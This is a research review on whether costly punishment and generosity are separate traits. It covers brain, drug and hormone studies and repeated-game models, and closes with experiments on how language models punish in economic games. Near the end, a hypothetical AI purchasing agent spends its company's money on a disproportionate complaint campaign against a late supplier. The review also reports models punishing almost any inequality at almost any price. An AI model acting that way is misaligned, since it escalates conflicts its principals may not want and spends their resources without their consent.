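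## Brain, hormones and emotions

Some animals punish without being generous, but people might still rely on one mechanism for giving and punishing. Brain scans can show whether the same regions are active when people give and when they punish, but not whether those regions cause either behaviour. Studies of drugs and brain damage provide better evidence, because drugs and damage can change one behaviour while the other stays the same. Experimenters have also tested causes by making people angry or afraid before a set of games, but this tends to change several feelings at once.

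Suppose a drug makes people more generous. The theories discussed so far disagree about what should happen to punishment.

| Theory | Effect on punishment |
|---|---|
| Strong reciprocity: one disposition to share and to punish | It increases |
| A single weight on other people's money | It decreases |
| Separate motives | It need not change |

In models where a single parameter (ρ) governs both positive and negative reciprocity, a drug that raised ρ would increase both. But a drug could also change both by acting on two separate mechanisms, so finding such a drug would not prove that one parameter governs them.

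### Reward regions

In the best-known brain study of punishment, *The Neural Basis of Altruistic Punishment* (2004), de Quervain, Fischbacher and colleagues measured blood flow in the brains of 14 men who had just lost money in a trust game. Each man had sent 10 units to a trustee, who ended up with 50 and kept them all. The man then had a minute to decide how many punishment points to assign, up to 20. He faced four versions of this choice:

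| Version | Cost to him per point | Loss to the trustee per point | Men who punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly | 1 | 2 | 12 of 14 |
| Free | 0 | 2 | 14 of 14 |
| Symbolic | 0 | 0 | – |
| Costly, but a random device had made the trustee's choice | 1 | 2 | 3 of 14 |

The caudate, the reward-related structure that was larger in some of the Tokyo punishers, was more active in the first two versions than in the last two. A wish to reduce the trustee's lead can't fully explain this, because the lead was just as large when the random device made the choice.

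Men with more caudate activity also spent more on costly punishment. Harsher punishment might simply produce more activity, so De Quervain and colleagues looked at the 11 men who had all chosen the maximum punishment when it was free. Those with more caudate activity in the free version spent more when they had to pay, which suggests that the activity reflected how much satisfaction they expected from punishing. But a correlation among 11 people is very imprecise, and correlations that reach significance in such small samples tend to be exaggerated.

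Inferring a feeling from activity in a brain region is also risky, because most regions are active in many situations. Suppose the caudate is active in 80 percent of tasks that people find satisfying and in 40 percent of those they don't. If we thought before the scan that satisfaction was 50 percent likely, seeing the activity should raise our estimate only to 67 percent (0.8 / 1.2). Even if caudate activity does reflect reward here, the men may have punished to avoid the bad feeling of letting a cheat get away with it, as de Quervain and colleagues acknowledge.

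Giving activates some of the same brain regions as punishment. *The Neural Basis of and a Common Neural Circuitry in Different Types of Pro-social Behavior* describes an experiment in which people who had already received a sum of money showed more reward activity when transferring money to someone else than to themselves. The striatum, which includes the caudate, is active both when observers of an unfair split punish the offender and when they help the victim. Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc (2023), in *Economic and social values in the brain*, cite studies in which mutual cooperation and punishing defectors both activated the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain whose activity seems to reflect how much people value things.

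This overlap in brain activity is weak evidence against a clean separation between giving and punishing. The same prefrontal region responds to wine and to music, but that doesn't mean people who love wine must love music. The brain may use one region to compare options that are attractive for different reasons. Scans also average over many neurons, so separate groups for giving and punishing could look like a single active region.

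*Video games as stimuli in neuroimaging studies* reports that the anterior insula responded to unfair offers whether people were playing for themselves or for someone else, but the ventromedial prefrontal cortex responded only when they were playing for themselves. Second-party and third-party punishment may therefore begin with partly different reactions. *Interactive effects of OXTR and GAD1 on envy-associated behaviors and neural responses* reports that being behind produced a stronger response in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion, among people whose choices showed more envy. The researchers found no activity that correlated with guilt, but a scan can easily miss a real correlation.

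### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

Krajbich and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, tested six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. The researchers estimated envy and guilt parameters from the patients' choices across dictator, ultimatum and trust games. Compared with control subjects, the patients gave less, returned less of the money entrusted to them, and had significantly lower estimated guilt. Their expectations about other people were normal and their choices were no more random than the controls', so the researchers concluded that the damage had specifically reduced guilt.

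This seems to reduce giving without affecting punishment, but six patients are too few to show that envy was unaffected. No matter how many healthy people the researchers include for comparison, a difference must be at least about 1.1 standard deviations, which is very large, for them to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

Other studies support the effect on generosity. Beadle, Paradiso and Tranel (2018), in *Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Is Critical for Helping Others Who Are Suffering*, tried to arouse empathy in patients with damage to this region, but the patients still gave less than other people. In *Human ventromedial prefrontal cortex is necessary for prosocial motivation*, 25 such patients chose between resting and making an effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. They put less effort into helping others than 40 healthy people did, and less than 15 patients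 with damage elsewhere in the brain. But while damage nearer the middle of the region made people less prosocial, damage further to the side made them more prosocial than patients with damage elsewhere.

The evidence on how ventromedial damage affects punishment is contradictory. Messimeris and colleagues report that in early studies, patients with this damage rejected unfair ultimatum offers more often than healthy people. In a later study, they did so only when the money was an abstract amount to be paid later, not when they could see the cash. A more recent study found them more willing than others to accept unfair offers. The evidence on cooperation is also mixed, since one study found that these patients cooperated more in a public goods game.

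This pattern could arise because the region matters for giving but hardly matters for punishment. It could also arise because the studies typically have ten patients or fewer, with injuries that differ in cause and location. A second group of patients who gave normally but no longer punished would be much stronger evidence of separate mechanisms, because it would rule out the possibility that giving is just easier to disrupt.

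*Altered third‐party punishment in Huntington's disease* reports that patients spent less than healthy people on punishing others as observers, but rejected unfair ultimatum offers about as often. Huntington's disease severely damages the caudate, so the similar rejection rate is some evidence against the idea that people reject offers mainly because the caudate makes revenge rewarding.

### Serotonin

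Serotonin is a chemical messenger that affects much of the brain. Experimenters can lower serotonin levels for a few hours by depleting tryptophan, the amino acid the body uses to make it, or increase its effect with citalopram, an antidepressant. Molly Crockett's team did both, and other researchers have tried different drugs and doses.

| Treatment | Rejecting unfair offers | Punishing on behalf of others | Cooperating or giving |
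|---|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan depletion | More | Less | Less cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma |
| Citalopram | Less | – | Less selfish play in a prisoner's dilemma, after two weeks |
| MDMA, 100 mg | Less | No significant change | Larger ultimatum offers |
| Psilocybin, 2 mg into a vein | Less | – | – |
| Extra tryptophan, 2.8 g a day for six days | No significant change | – | – |

Siegel and Crockett (2013), in *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior*, propose that serotonin increases the value people place on others' outcomes. In the single-scale view of spite and altruism, this means serotonin raises the weight w. The proposal explains why depleting serotonin made people both less cooperative and more likely to reject low offers, a combination that strong reciprocity can't easily explain.

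Serotonin could be acting on two mechanisms. In a brain-scanning experiment by Crockett's team, serotonin depletion weakened the response to fair offers in the lower part of the striatum. It also strengthened the response in the upper part, including the caudate, when people rejected unfair offers. Siegel and Crockett associate the lower-striatum response with a preference for fairness and the upper-striatum response with negative reciprocity. People whose upper-striatum response changed more also showed a larger change in how often they rejected offers.

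The result for observers is harder to explain with a single weight on other people's money. Gabay, Carhart-Harris and colleagues (2018) note in *Psilocybin and MDMA reduce costly punishment in the Ultimatum Game* that after depletion people were less willing to pay to punish on behalf of others. If they simply cared less about other people's money, they should have punished more in both roles. The opposite effects, like the generosity of Tokyo's third-party punishers, suggest that rejecting a bad offer and punishing for a stranger depend on different motives. However, Crockett's team warned that the two games were not directly comparable.

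Gabay and colleagues made the comparison more direct by having people decide whether to accept ultimatum offers for themselves and for a third party. Twenty men took MDMA on one day and a placebo on another. MDMA cut the odds that they would reject an unfair offer to themselves by 43 percent (95 percent interval 20 to 59 percent). It cut the odds that they would reject an unfair offer to a third party by 32 percent (95 percent interval from a 55 percent reduction to a 1 percent increase). The researchers conclude that MDMA changed only how often the men rejected unfair offers to themselves, but the two estimates are too close and too imprecise to show that.

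On MDMA, the men rejected fewer offers and also made larger ones. Both results could be explained by the men caring more about how much money others received, though people also make larger ultimatum offers when they fear rejection. All the men had taken MDMA before, so many could probably tell which day they had received it.

In a study of 19 men, psilocybin roughly halved the odds of rejecting unfair offers from people. It lowered the odds even more for random offers from a computer, where a rejection hurt only the men. The drug may have made them less inclined to turn down money in general, rather than less vengeful. They also knew they had taken it, and the session without the drug always came first.

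Attempts to extend the serotonin results have had mixed success. Bengart, Gruendler and Vogt (2021), in *Acute tryptophan depletion in healthy subjects increases preferences for negative reciprocity*, used a different game, in which players choose between aggressive and cooperative strategies. Depletion strengthened negative reciprocity, defined as choosing aggression when expecting it from the other player. But Cerit, Schuur and colleagues (2015), in *Tryptophan supplementation and the response to unfairness in healthy volunteers*, gave extra tryptophan or a placebo to 47 people and found no significant effect on ultimatum decisions, and the nonsignificant difference was in the opposite direction from the one expected.

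Serotonin may also affect how people respond to the threat of punishment. Schroeder, McElreath and Nettle (2013), in *Variants at serotonin transporter and 2A receptor genes predict cooperative behavior*, studied 184 students in groups of four. When nobody could punish, carriers of a variant of one serotonin gene contributed more to a public good, giving 4.9 tokens in the last round while others gave 1.9. When players could punish, this difference shrank and a variant of another gene predicted contributions instead. The result fits the earlier point that willing cooperation and cooperation under threat have partly different causes, but single-gene studies with samples this small often fail to replicate.

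### Testosterone

The first evidence linking testosterone to rejecting low offers came from 26 male graduate students at Harvard. In *High-testosterone men reject low ultimatum game offers* (Burnham, 2007), proposers could offer either $25 or $5 out of $40. The six men who rejected $5 had an average testosterone level of 383 picomoles per litre, compared with 251 for the 20 who accepted. The men who offered $25 also had higher levels than those who offered $5, but the difference was not significant.

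In *Testosterone causes both prosocial and antisocial status-enhancing behaviors in human males* (2016), Dreher and colleagues injected 40 men with testosterone or a placebo. After accepting or rejecting an ultimatum offer, each man could pay to punish or reward the proposer. Testosterone made the men more likely to punish, and those with higher levels punished unfair proposers more. It also made them more likely to reward large offers, and to give bigger rewards. Dreher and colleagues think testosterone promotes whatever behaviour raises a man's status.

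Of all the drug results, this one best fits the models that represent reciprocity with a single number, since it suggests that one cause strengthens both gratitude and revenge. It doesn't support the broader claim of strong reciprocity, because the men were repaying proposers rather than giving to strangers.

A much larger trial casts doubt on most of this research. In *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences* (2025), Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues gave 1,000 men in Canada either 11 mg of testosterone in a nasal gel or a placebo. In earlier work, this dose raised blood testosterone by 60 to 80 percent.

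| Behaviour | Effect of testosterone | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting unfair offers | 1.5 percentage points more | −2.6 to 5.6 |
| Giving as dictator, out of $10 | 4 cents less | −30 to 22 cents |
| Share returned as trustee | 0.4 percentage points more | −1.5 to 2.2 |

Men with naturally higher testosterone did not reject more unfair offers either. Burnham's averages imply a correlation of about 0.6, and the new study was large enough to detect a correlation of 0.12. Dreber and colleagues also cite a study of 1,002 people that found no link between testosterone measured in hair and decisions in dictator, trust or ultimatum games.

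Earlier trials had disagreed. *Testosterone administration does not affect men's rejections of low ultimatum game offers* (Cueva, Roberts and colleagues, 2017) found no effect, while *Testosterone Administration Related Differences in Brain Activation during the Ultimatum Game* found weak signs that testosterone made people accept more unfair offers. Dreber and colleagues found that the earlier experiments reporting significant effects had samples of only 24 to 118 people. Many also lacked a plan published in advance, which made it easier to report whichever comparison came out significant.

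The Canadian trial did not directly replicate Dreher and colleagues' experiment. Both found that testosterone had no effect on ultimatum rejections, but Dreher and colleagues found an effect on the punishments and rewards that followed, a stage the Canadian trial didn't include. The Canadian trial did test one form of positive reciprocity, returning money in a trust game, and testosterone didn't change that either. Because testosterone changed neither giving nor punishing in this trial, the results can't show whether the two are separate.

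### Fear and anger

In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, Chierchia, Parianen Lesemann and colleagues (2021) used the same 12 measures as in their puppy experiment. They frightened 56 people with the prospect of a job interview with two detached interviewers in lab coats, and angered another 56 by unfairly criticizing a short essay each had written. The control group was the same 63 people as in the puppy experiment.

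The games again produced two factors, with a correlation of −0.1 between cooperation and punishment. The shared control group means this is not a fully independent replication.

Frightened people scored 0.45 higher on cooperation than angry people. The difference was 0.99 among people who had made mostly selfish choices in a separate test, and it was not significant among prosocial people. Chierchia and colleagues suggest that fear makes selfish people cooperate because they want protection. If so, a person can become more cooperative without caring more about others.

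Neither emotion significantly affected punishment, whether people were selfish or prosocial. Taken at face value, the emotions changed only cooperation, as the puppies did. But only 16 of the frightened people and 17 of the angry ones counted as selfish, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on punishment. Neither group differed significantly from the control group in cooperation either.

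Surprisingly, anger had no effect on punishment, although Chierchia and colleagues cite several earlier experiments in which it did. One possible reason is that the participants were angry with the person who had criticised their essay, not with the players they could punish. In Nottingham, by contrast, free riders and conditional cooperators punished a player more when that player's contribution had made them angrier.

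Rejections can also change without a similar change in anger. In the early studies of ventromedial damage, patients rejected more unfair offers than healthy people but reported normal anger. Changes in mood did not explain the effects of tryptophan depletion and citalopram on rejections. The responders in Utrecht were angrier in the impunity game, where they rejected less. Anger at an offender may give people a reason to punish, but whether they act on it seems to depend on other things, including how the punishment would affect the offender.

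## Is readiness to punish defectors cooperative or conflict-prone?

Even if willingness to pay to punish free riders is a separate trait from generosity, it may still be cooperative, since everyone in the group gains when free riders start to contribute. But it may also be a source of conflict, since punishment destroys money and can start a feud. Experiments support both descriptions. Which one fits depends on how a person punishes, whether they have judged the target correctly and whether the target can retaliate.

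### The case for calling it cooperative

In the earlier example, one of three full contributors spends 4 tokens to take 12 from a free rider. If he contributes 20 tokens in the next round as a result, each of the three earns 8 more tokens than if he had kept free riding. The punisher gains 4 tokens overall, while the two who did not punish gain 8 each. Punishment is therefore itself a public good, as Toshio Yamagishi argued in 1986.

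Yamagishi tested this idea with groups whose members could contribute to a shared sanctioning system. When he repeated the experiment with 48 North American groups, the main results held. The Americans cooperated more than the Japanese participants when there was no sanctioning system, but he did not find the difference he had predicted in how much the two nationalities paid for one.

Punishment can raise contributions a great deal. In an experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter, people in groups that stayed together for ten rounds contributed an average of 7.5 of their 20 tokens without punishment and 17 with it. In the last round, the averages were 3.2 and 18.2 (figures from Nikiforakis, 2004, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*).

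Higher contributions don't guarantee higher earnings. In the example, the punishment destroys 16 tokens. The group earns 12 more tokens per round once the defector contributes everything, so he has to do so for two rounds before the group's gain exceeds its loss. Punishment should therefore be more profitable in long games.

Yong (2008), in *Why punishment is worth it in the end*, describes an experiment by Gächter and colleagues. In it, 207 people played in groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds. In the short games, punishment raised contributions by 3.6 tokens but lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens per round. In the long games, it raised contributions by 9.6 tokens and earnings by about 3. People who knew they would play 50 rounds contributed more and punished more mildly from the start.

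Punishers need not be cooperators to get free riders to cooperate. In the simulations in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* (Krasnow, Delton and colleagues, 2015), each agent had one probability of cooperating and a separate probability of punishing free riders, and the two could evolve independently. A punished free rider cooperated from then on whenever the agent that had punished it was present. Punishing could therefore benefit the punisher directly, and both punishment and cooperation evolved easily. However, the model did not let agents punish cooperators.

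### The case for calling it conflict-prone

In *Winners don't punish*, Dreber, Rand and colleagues had 104 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. Cooperating cost a player 1 unit and gave the partner 2 or 3 units, depending on the session. Defecting gained the player 1 unit and cost the partner 1. In some sessions, players could also pay 1 unit to make the partner lose 4.

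The third option raised cooperation from 21 to 52 percent of decisions when cooperating was worth 2 units to the partner, and from 43 to 60 percent when it was worth 3. Average earnings did not change significantly. People who punished more earned less, and in one version the five highest earners never punished.

If punishment is a public good, the people who provide it should earn less than those who leave it to others, so punishers' low earnings don't show that punishing is uncooperative. The unchanged average earnings are better evidence that it is, because the extra cooperation produced no detectable gain for the group. But a typical pairing lasted only three or four rounds, which gave any gain little time to build up. The highest earners also retaliated, but they tended to do it by defecting in return, so they withheld a benefit from the partner without paying extra to hurt him.

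A more serious problem is that targets can retaliate. Nikiforakis added a stage in which people who had been punished could pay to reduce their punishers' earnings. They did so after 25 percent of punishments in groups that changed every round and 30 percent in fixed groups. In the fixed groups, contributions fell from about 12 tokens to about 3.5 over ten rounds.

The threat of retaliation made people punish less often, and the punishment that remained was less effective. Only 30 percent of those punished in the fixed groups contributed more afterwards, compared with 89 percent in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. One participant assigned 77 punishment points without getting the others to cooperate more, and ended up contributing less too. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that groups earned less than they did with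 no punishment at all.

*In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis, 2012) tested whether a longer game would solve this problem. In the experiment, 120 students in Melbourne played 30 rounds in fixed groups of four. In some groups, members could punish once per round, and their identification numbers changed every round. In others, the numbers stayed fixed and members could keep punishing one another within a round. This table shows averages per person per round in the second half of the game.

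| | Contribution | Earnings | Punishment points assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No punishment | 4.5 | 22.7 | – |
| Punishment without retaliation | 14.8 | 27.7 | 0.29 |
| Punishment with retaliation | 12.5 | 24.3 | 0.80 |

Punishment raised earnings significantly when there was no retaliation, but with retaliation, earnings did not differ significantly from those in either of the other rows. Each punishment point destroys 4 tokens, so the extra punishment accounts for about 2 tokens of the last row's 3.4-token shortfall relative to the middle row. Most of that extra punishment came from feuds in two of the ten groups. Retaliation can evidently wipe out the long-run benefit of punishment in some groups, but ten groups are too few to show how often.

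Punishers also make mistakes about who deserves punishment. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) found that when players saw one another's contributions accurately, more severe punishment led to higher earnings. When they saw contributions with some error, the standard form of punishment lowered earnings even in long games. Some people also punish contributors knowingly, as the antisocial punishment in Muscat and Athens showed.

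The largest experiment on the subject suggests that each case is right in some settings. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, varied 14 features of the game across 360 conditions with 7,100 people. Punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of what people had. But it lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is a group's earnings if nobody contributes and 1 is its earnings if everybody contributes everything.

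In a second wave, Alsobay and colleagues tried 20 new designs and ran each with and without punishment 8 to 12 times. Punishment cut efficiency from 0.72 to 0.40 in the worst case and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 in the best. The true range is probably narrower, because only about 37 percent of the variation between designs reflected real differences rather than chance.

Whether players could talk to each other was by far the best predictor of whether punishment would help. Longer games made punishment more effective only when players could talk. This doesn't always hold, though. The students in Melbourne could not talk, but punishment without retaliation still eventually became beneficial.

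### Retaliation and mistakes in a repeated game

Retaliation can both protect cooperation and destroy it, as a small calculation shows. Suppose two players meet for a very long series of rounds, with the payoffs from one of Dreber and colleagues' games. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets −2. Each move has a 1 percent chance of being the opposite of what the player intended.

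Retaliation here means defecting in return. It is not costly punishment in the strict sense, because defecting earns a player 2 more in that round, but it raises the same question about when to stop. Here are four policies, with the average payoff per round that each leads to:

| Policy | Both players follow it | It meets someone who always tries to defect | What that defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|
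| Always cooperate | 1.98 | −1.94 | 3.94 |
| Tit for tat: copy the other's last move | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Forgiving tit for tat: the same, but ignore a third of defections | 1.94 | −0.65 | 1.35 |
| Permanent retaliation: defect for ever after the first defection | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Unconditional cooperation does best when both players follow it, but a defector can exploit it in every round. Tit for tat removes the reward for defecting, but it also punishes mistakes. If Anna defects by accident, Ben defects in the next round and Anna in the one after that. They keep alternating, with the defector earning 4 and the cooperator −2 each round, until another mistake either restores cooperation or leaves them both defecting. In the long run, each cooperates only half the time and earns an average of 1 per round.

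With the forgiving version, an accidental defection leads to two retaliations on average before a player forgives, but defecting is still unprofitable. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 at once and loses 4 in the next round if the partner retaliates. Since the partner retaliates two-thirds of the time, the expected loss is about 2.7. If the partner ignored more than half of all defections, the expected loss would fall below 2 and defecting would become profitable. This limit is lower in a shorter relationship. With a 75 percent chance of another round, as in the experiment, defecting becomes profitable if the partner ignores more than a third of defections.

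Permanent retaliation is the strongest deterrent, but it is the worst policy for two well-meaning players because they hardly ever cooperate again after the first accident, which comes after about 50 rounds on average. In a game of ten rounds, though, there is an 82 percent chance that no accident happens, and permanent retaliation then looks exactly like unconditional cooperation.

### Classifying the policy instead of the act

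Tit for tat and permanent retaliation both answer a first defection with a defection, so we can't tell from a single act of retaliation which policy a player follows. It makes more sense to classify the whole policy, mostly by asking four questions.

**Whom does the agent punish?** The representative American sample showed that many people who punish defectors also punish cooperators. People also disagree about what counts as cheating. In *Fairness Perceptions and Prosocial Emotions in the Power to Take*, Reuben and van Winden studied a game in which one player claims part of another's money, and the other can destroy her own money to leave less to take. Players who claimed more than they themselves thought fair felt more shame and guilt, especially after being punished, which led them to claim less the next time. But players' ideas of a fair claim varied widely, so a target who thinks he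 has done nothing wrong may see the punishment as an attack.

Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda*, a research plan from the Center on Long-Term Risk, distinguishes disproportionate punishment from norm enforcement and deterrence. A natural way to judge whether a punishment is disproportionate is to compare it with the smallest penalty that would make defecting unprofitable.

Whether readiness to punish is cooperative or conflict-prone depends partly on whether the punishment stops when the other player returns to cooperation. This is the main difference between forgiving tit for tat and permanent retaliation. It also matters for deterrence, because a target who will be punished whatever he does next has no reason to cooperate again.

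Many people punish even when it can't deter anyone. Fudenberg and Pathak (2008), in *Unobserved Punishment Supports Cooperation*, found that people spent money to punish others even when nobody would see the punishment until the session was over. The men in Zurich similarly punished trustees who would never find out. Fudenberg and Pathak take their result as support for the view that people enjoy punishing.

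A willingness to punish even when it can't deter anyone is hard to classify as cooperative or conflict-prone. It can support cooperation, because people who expect revenge have a reason to behave well. In Fudenberg and Pathak's experiment, players kept cooperating even though they couldn't see whether anyone was punishing. An agent that punishes only when it expects some benefit may be easier to exploit in the last round. Punishing without any prospect of deterrence is therefore a concern mainly when the agent also picks the wrong targets, punishes too harshly or won't stop.

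### Four hard cases

The free riders in Nottingham who punished people for contributing less than they did chose the same targets most people would. They met their groups only once, so we can't tell whether they would have stopped if the target had improved. Their punishment could still support cooperation in the target's next group, so we can call it cooperative in its effect even though the punishers were free riders themselves.

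A contributor who punishes a free rider in the last round of a game gains nothing from it, and neither does the group. Her policy still protects cooperation when others know about it, provided she takes about as much as he gained by free riding and would not have punished him if he had contributed. The same act is part of a more dangerous policy if she saves her harshest punishment for the last round because nobody can retaliate.

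Suppose instead that a free rider punishes a contributor, and she punishes him in return. Because he punished a cooperator, her retaliation could discourage antisocial punishment. But he may have been retaliating for a punishment in an earlier round, and he may see hers as the next move in a feud. Whether she stops if he does matters most here, because the feud can't end if both of them always retaliate.

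Finally, suppose an AI agent buys parts for a small company. A supplier's agent promises delivery by Friday, but the parts arrive the following Tuesday, which costs the company $200. The AI agent could claim $200 in compensation, or place its orders elsewhere until the supplier pays. It could also spend $100 of the company's money on a campaign of complaints that would cost the supplier $5,000.

The first two responses are proportionate and easy to reverse, and they protect the company from further losses. The campaign is conflict-prone, particularly if it continues after the supplier has paid or if the company will never deal with that supplier again. The delay may also have been an accident, and if the supplier's agent answers every hostile move in kind, one late delivery could start the same alternation as in the tit-for-tat example. The company also pays for the punishment, so an agent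 that punishes freely has not shown that it would bear the cost itself, and the company may not want the fight.

### Why giving and punishing need separate scores

A researcher who regards punishing defectors as cooperative might add it to giving and report one score for prosocial behaviour. Suppose two agents are each rated from 0 to 10 on both. The first scores 8 for giving and 2 for punishing, so it shares with strangers and rarely reacts when someone cheats it. The second scores 2 for giving and 8 for punishing, so it shares little and readily accepts a loss to hurt anyone it believes has cheated. Both total 10, but they would behave very differently in a negotiation where one side misreads the other.

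Subtracting punishment from giving doesn't solve the problem. An agent that scores 8 on both and an agent that scores 2 on both would each get zero, although the first is far more likely both to help and to retaliate.

If giving and punishing are uncorrelated and vary equally, their sum correlates at 0.71 with each, so it captures only half of the variation in either one. A sum can also hide the fact that an intervention moved the two scores in opposite directions. In the puppy experiment, cooperation rose by 0.47 and punishment fell by 0.23, but the sum would rise by only 0.24.

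## What language models do when they can punish

The AI agent in the purchasing example would probably run on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Researchers have had such models play the same games as people. The researchers describe a game in a written prompt, ask for a decision, and repeat the prompt many times because the answers vary. Language models often pay to punish, but the same model can punish almost every time in one game and almost never in another. Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, so they are several generations old.

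### Giving and punishing when models reason

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had eight models play six one-shot games 100 times each. Four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and four were their non-reasoning counterparts. The players had points rather than money, and each prompt described anything else, such as future interaction, as uncertain.

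In the prompt for the second-party game, the model had given a partner 50 points, which doubled, and the partner had given nothing. The model could then spend 6 points to remove 30 from the partner. In the third-party game, it could do the same to a player who had taken points from someone else. This table shows the results for three of the four families.

| Model | Given as dictator, out of 100 | Cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma | Contributed to a public good | Punished as victim | Punished as observer |
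|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50 | 95% | 96% | 13% | 98% |
| o1 (reasoning) | 42 | 16% | 20% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 30 | 3% | 2% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49 | 3% | 23% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28 | 0% | 0% | 79% | 100% |

In the OpenAI and Google model families, giving and both kinds of punishment all fell. This is evidence against the traits being separate under that manipulation, since separate mechanisms could have moved in different directions.

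A stronger focus on earning points could explain why giving and punishment fall together. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found that reasoning models default to maximising expected gains when the prompt gives them no other goal. Giving and punishing both cost points, so a model with that goal should do less of each. As with higher stakes for people, this doesn't show that the most generous individuals punish most.

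Cooperation fell more than punishment. Gemini Thinking almost never cooperated, but it punished in about three-quarters of trials or more. This may be because punishing cost only 6 points, while cooperating cost 50 in the public goods game and 100 in the prisoner's dilemma.

The results for the DeepSeek and Claude families fit better with punishment being separate from generosity and cooperation. Their reasoning versions gave less and punished less as second parties, but they punished more as third parties and demanded more as ultimatum responders. DeepSeek-R1's lowest acceptable offer averaged 22 points out of 100, compared with 10 for DeepSeek-V3. R1 also never cooperated in 200 trials of the two dilemmas but punished an ungenerous partner in 79 percent of trials, much like the free riders in Nottingham. However, the prompt told R1 that it had just given 50 points, which it might not have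 chosen to do by itself.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because only Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the same model with reasoning switched on or off, and the other pairs may also differ in their training. Li and Shirado also prompted GPT-4o to reason in a chain of steps, and the share of trials in which it contributed to the public good fell from 96 percent to 33 percent with 15 steps. That experiment isolates reasoning better, but it didn't include punishment.

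### Almost any inequality, at almost any price

In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested how much the price of punishing affects a model's decisions. They compared 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults with GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. They created 1,017 agents from each model, each prompted with the age, gender and personality scores of one human participant.

Everyone played 60 rounds as an observer. In each round, one player split 30 points with another, and the splits ranged from 15–15 to 20–10. The observer had 10 points and could reduce the first player's total to zero by giving up a set number of them, from 0 to 9 depending on the round.

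All four models punished more often than people did. People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the price rose. The models' punishment jumped between a 15–15 split and a 16–14 split and then stayed high. Price affected the models less than it affected people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and R1, responded to price more like people did.

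Taking 16 points from someone who kept one point more than half is clearly disproportionate. But the game offered no milder penalty, so it can't show whether the models would have chosen one.

People and models also rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt about each split. More negative ratings went with more punishment (correlations of −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for R1 and −0.19 for people). Models punished less when the prompt didn't ask for ratings. Liu and colleagues conclude that something like emotion guides the models' choices. A simpler explanation is that a model continues the text in front of it, and punishing fits a text that already includes a very negative rating.

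### When models can reward as well

In the first table, GPT-4o punished in 98 percent of trials as an observer but only 13 percent as a victim. Envy can't explain the difference, because GPT-4o was further behind as a victim, with 50 points to the partner's 200, than as an observer, when it was 30 points behind the offender. Punishing narrowed the gap by 24 points in both cases. The wording might matter more, since the offender took points in the observer's game but only failed to give any in the victim's game.

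GPT-4o also hardly punished at all when it could reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game for 15 rounds. In every round, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and a group without, then decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute. Agents in the sanctioning group got another 20 tokens, and could spend each one to give another member one token or take away three. The prompts described the rules and past rounds without suggesting a goal. The researchers ran most models five times, but ran o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting only once.

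| | Average contribution | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | – | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high (reasoning) | 12.6 | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium (reasoning) | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low (reasoning) | 9.3 | 7% | 0.22 |
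| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Every model preferred rewards to punishments, whereas people preferred punishments. GPT-4o punished less than once for every 200 rewards it gave. A reward is a gift, because it costs the giver one token and gives the recipient one. Llama contributed as much as people did and rewarded far more than it punished, so a model can be cooperative and generous without being punitive.

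The reasoning models contributed less, and most of them had higher ratios of punishments to rewards. The ratio also rises when a model gives fewer rewards, so a higher ratio doesn't show that they punished more often.

### Punishing the people who contribute

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from Qwen 2.5, a family of open models from 2024, play the ten-round game of Herrmann and colleagues. The study used six model sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), with 24 groups of four in each setting.

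The 32-billion-parameter version mostly punished low contributors. The versions with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished high contributors more, by about 0.4 to 0.6 points for each extra token contributed. The other two sizes showed little preference. At every size, final contributions were 0.25 to 2.3 tokens lower when agents could punish. In the human experiments that Teo cites, punishment raised contributions by about 12 tokens.

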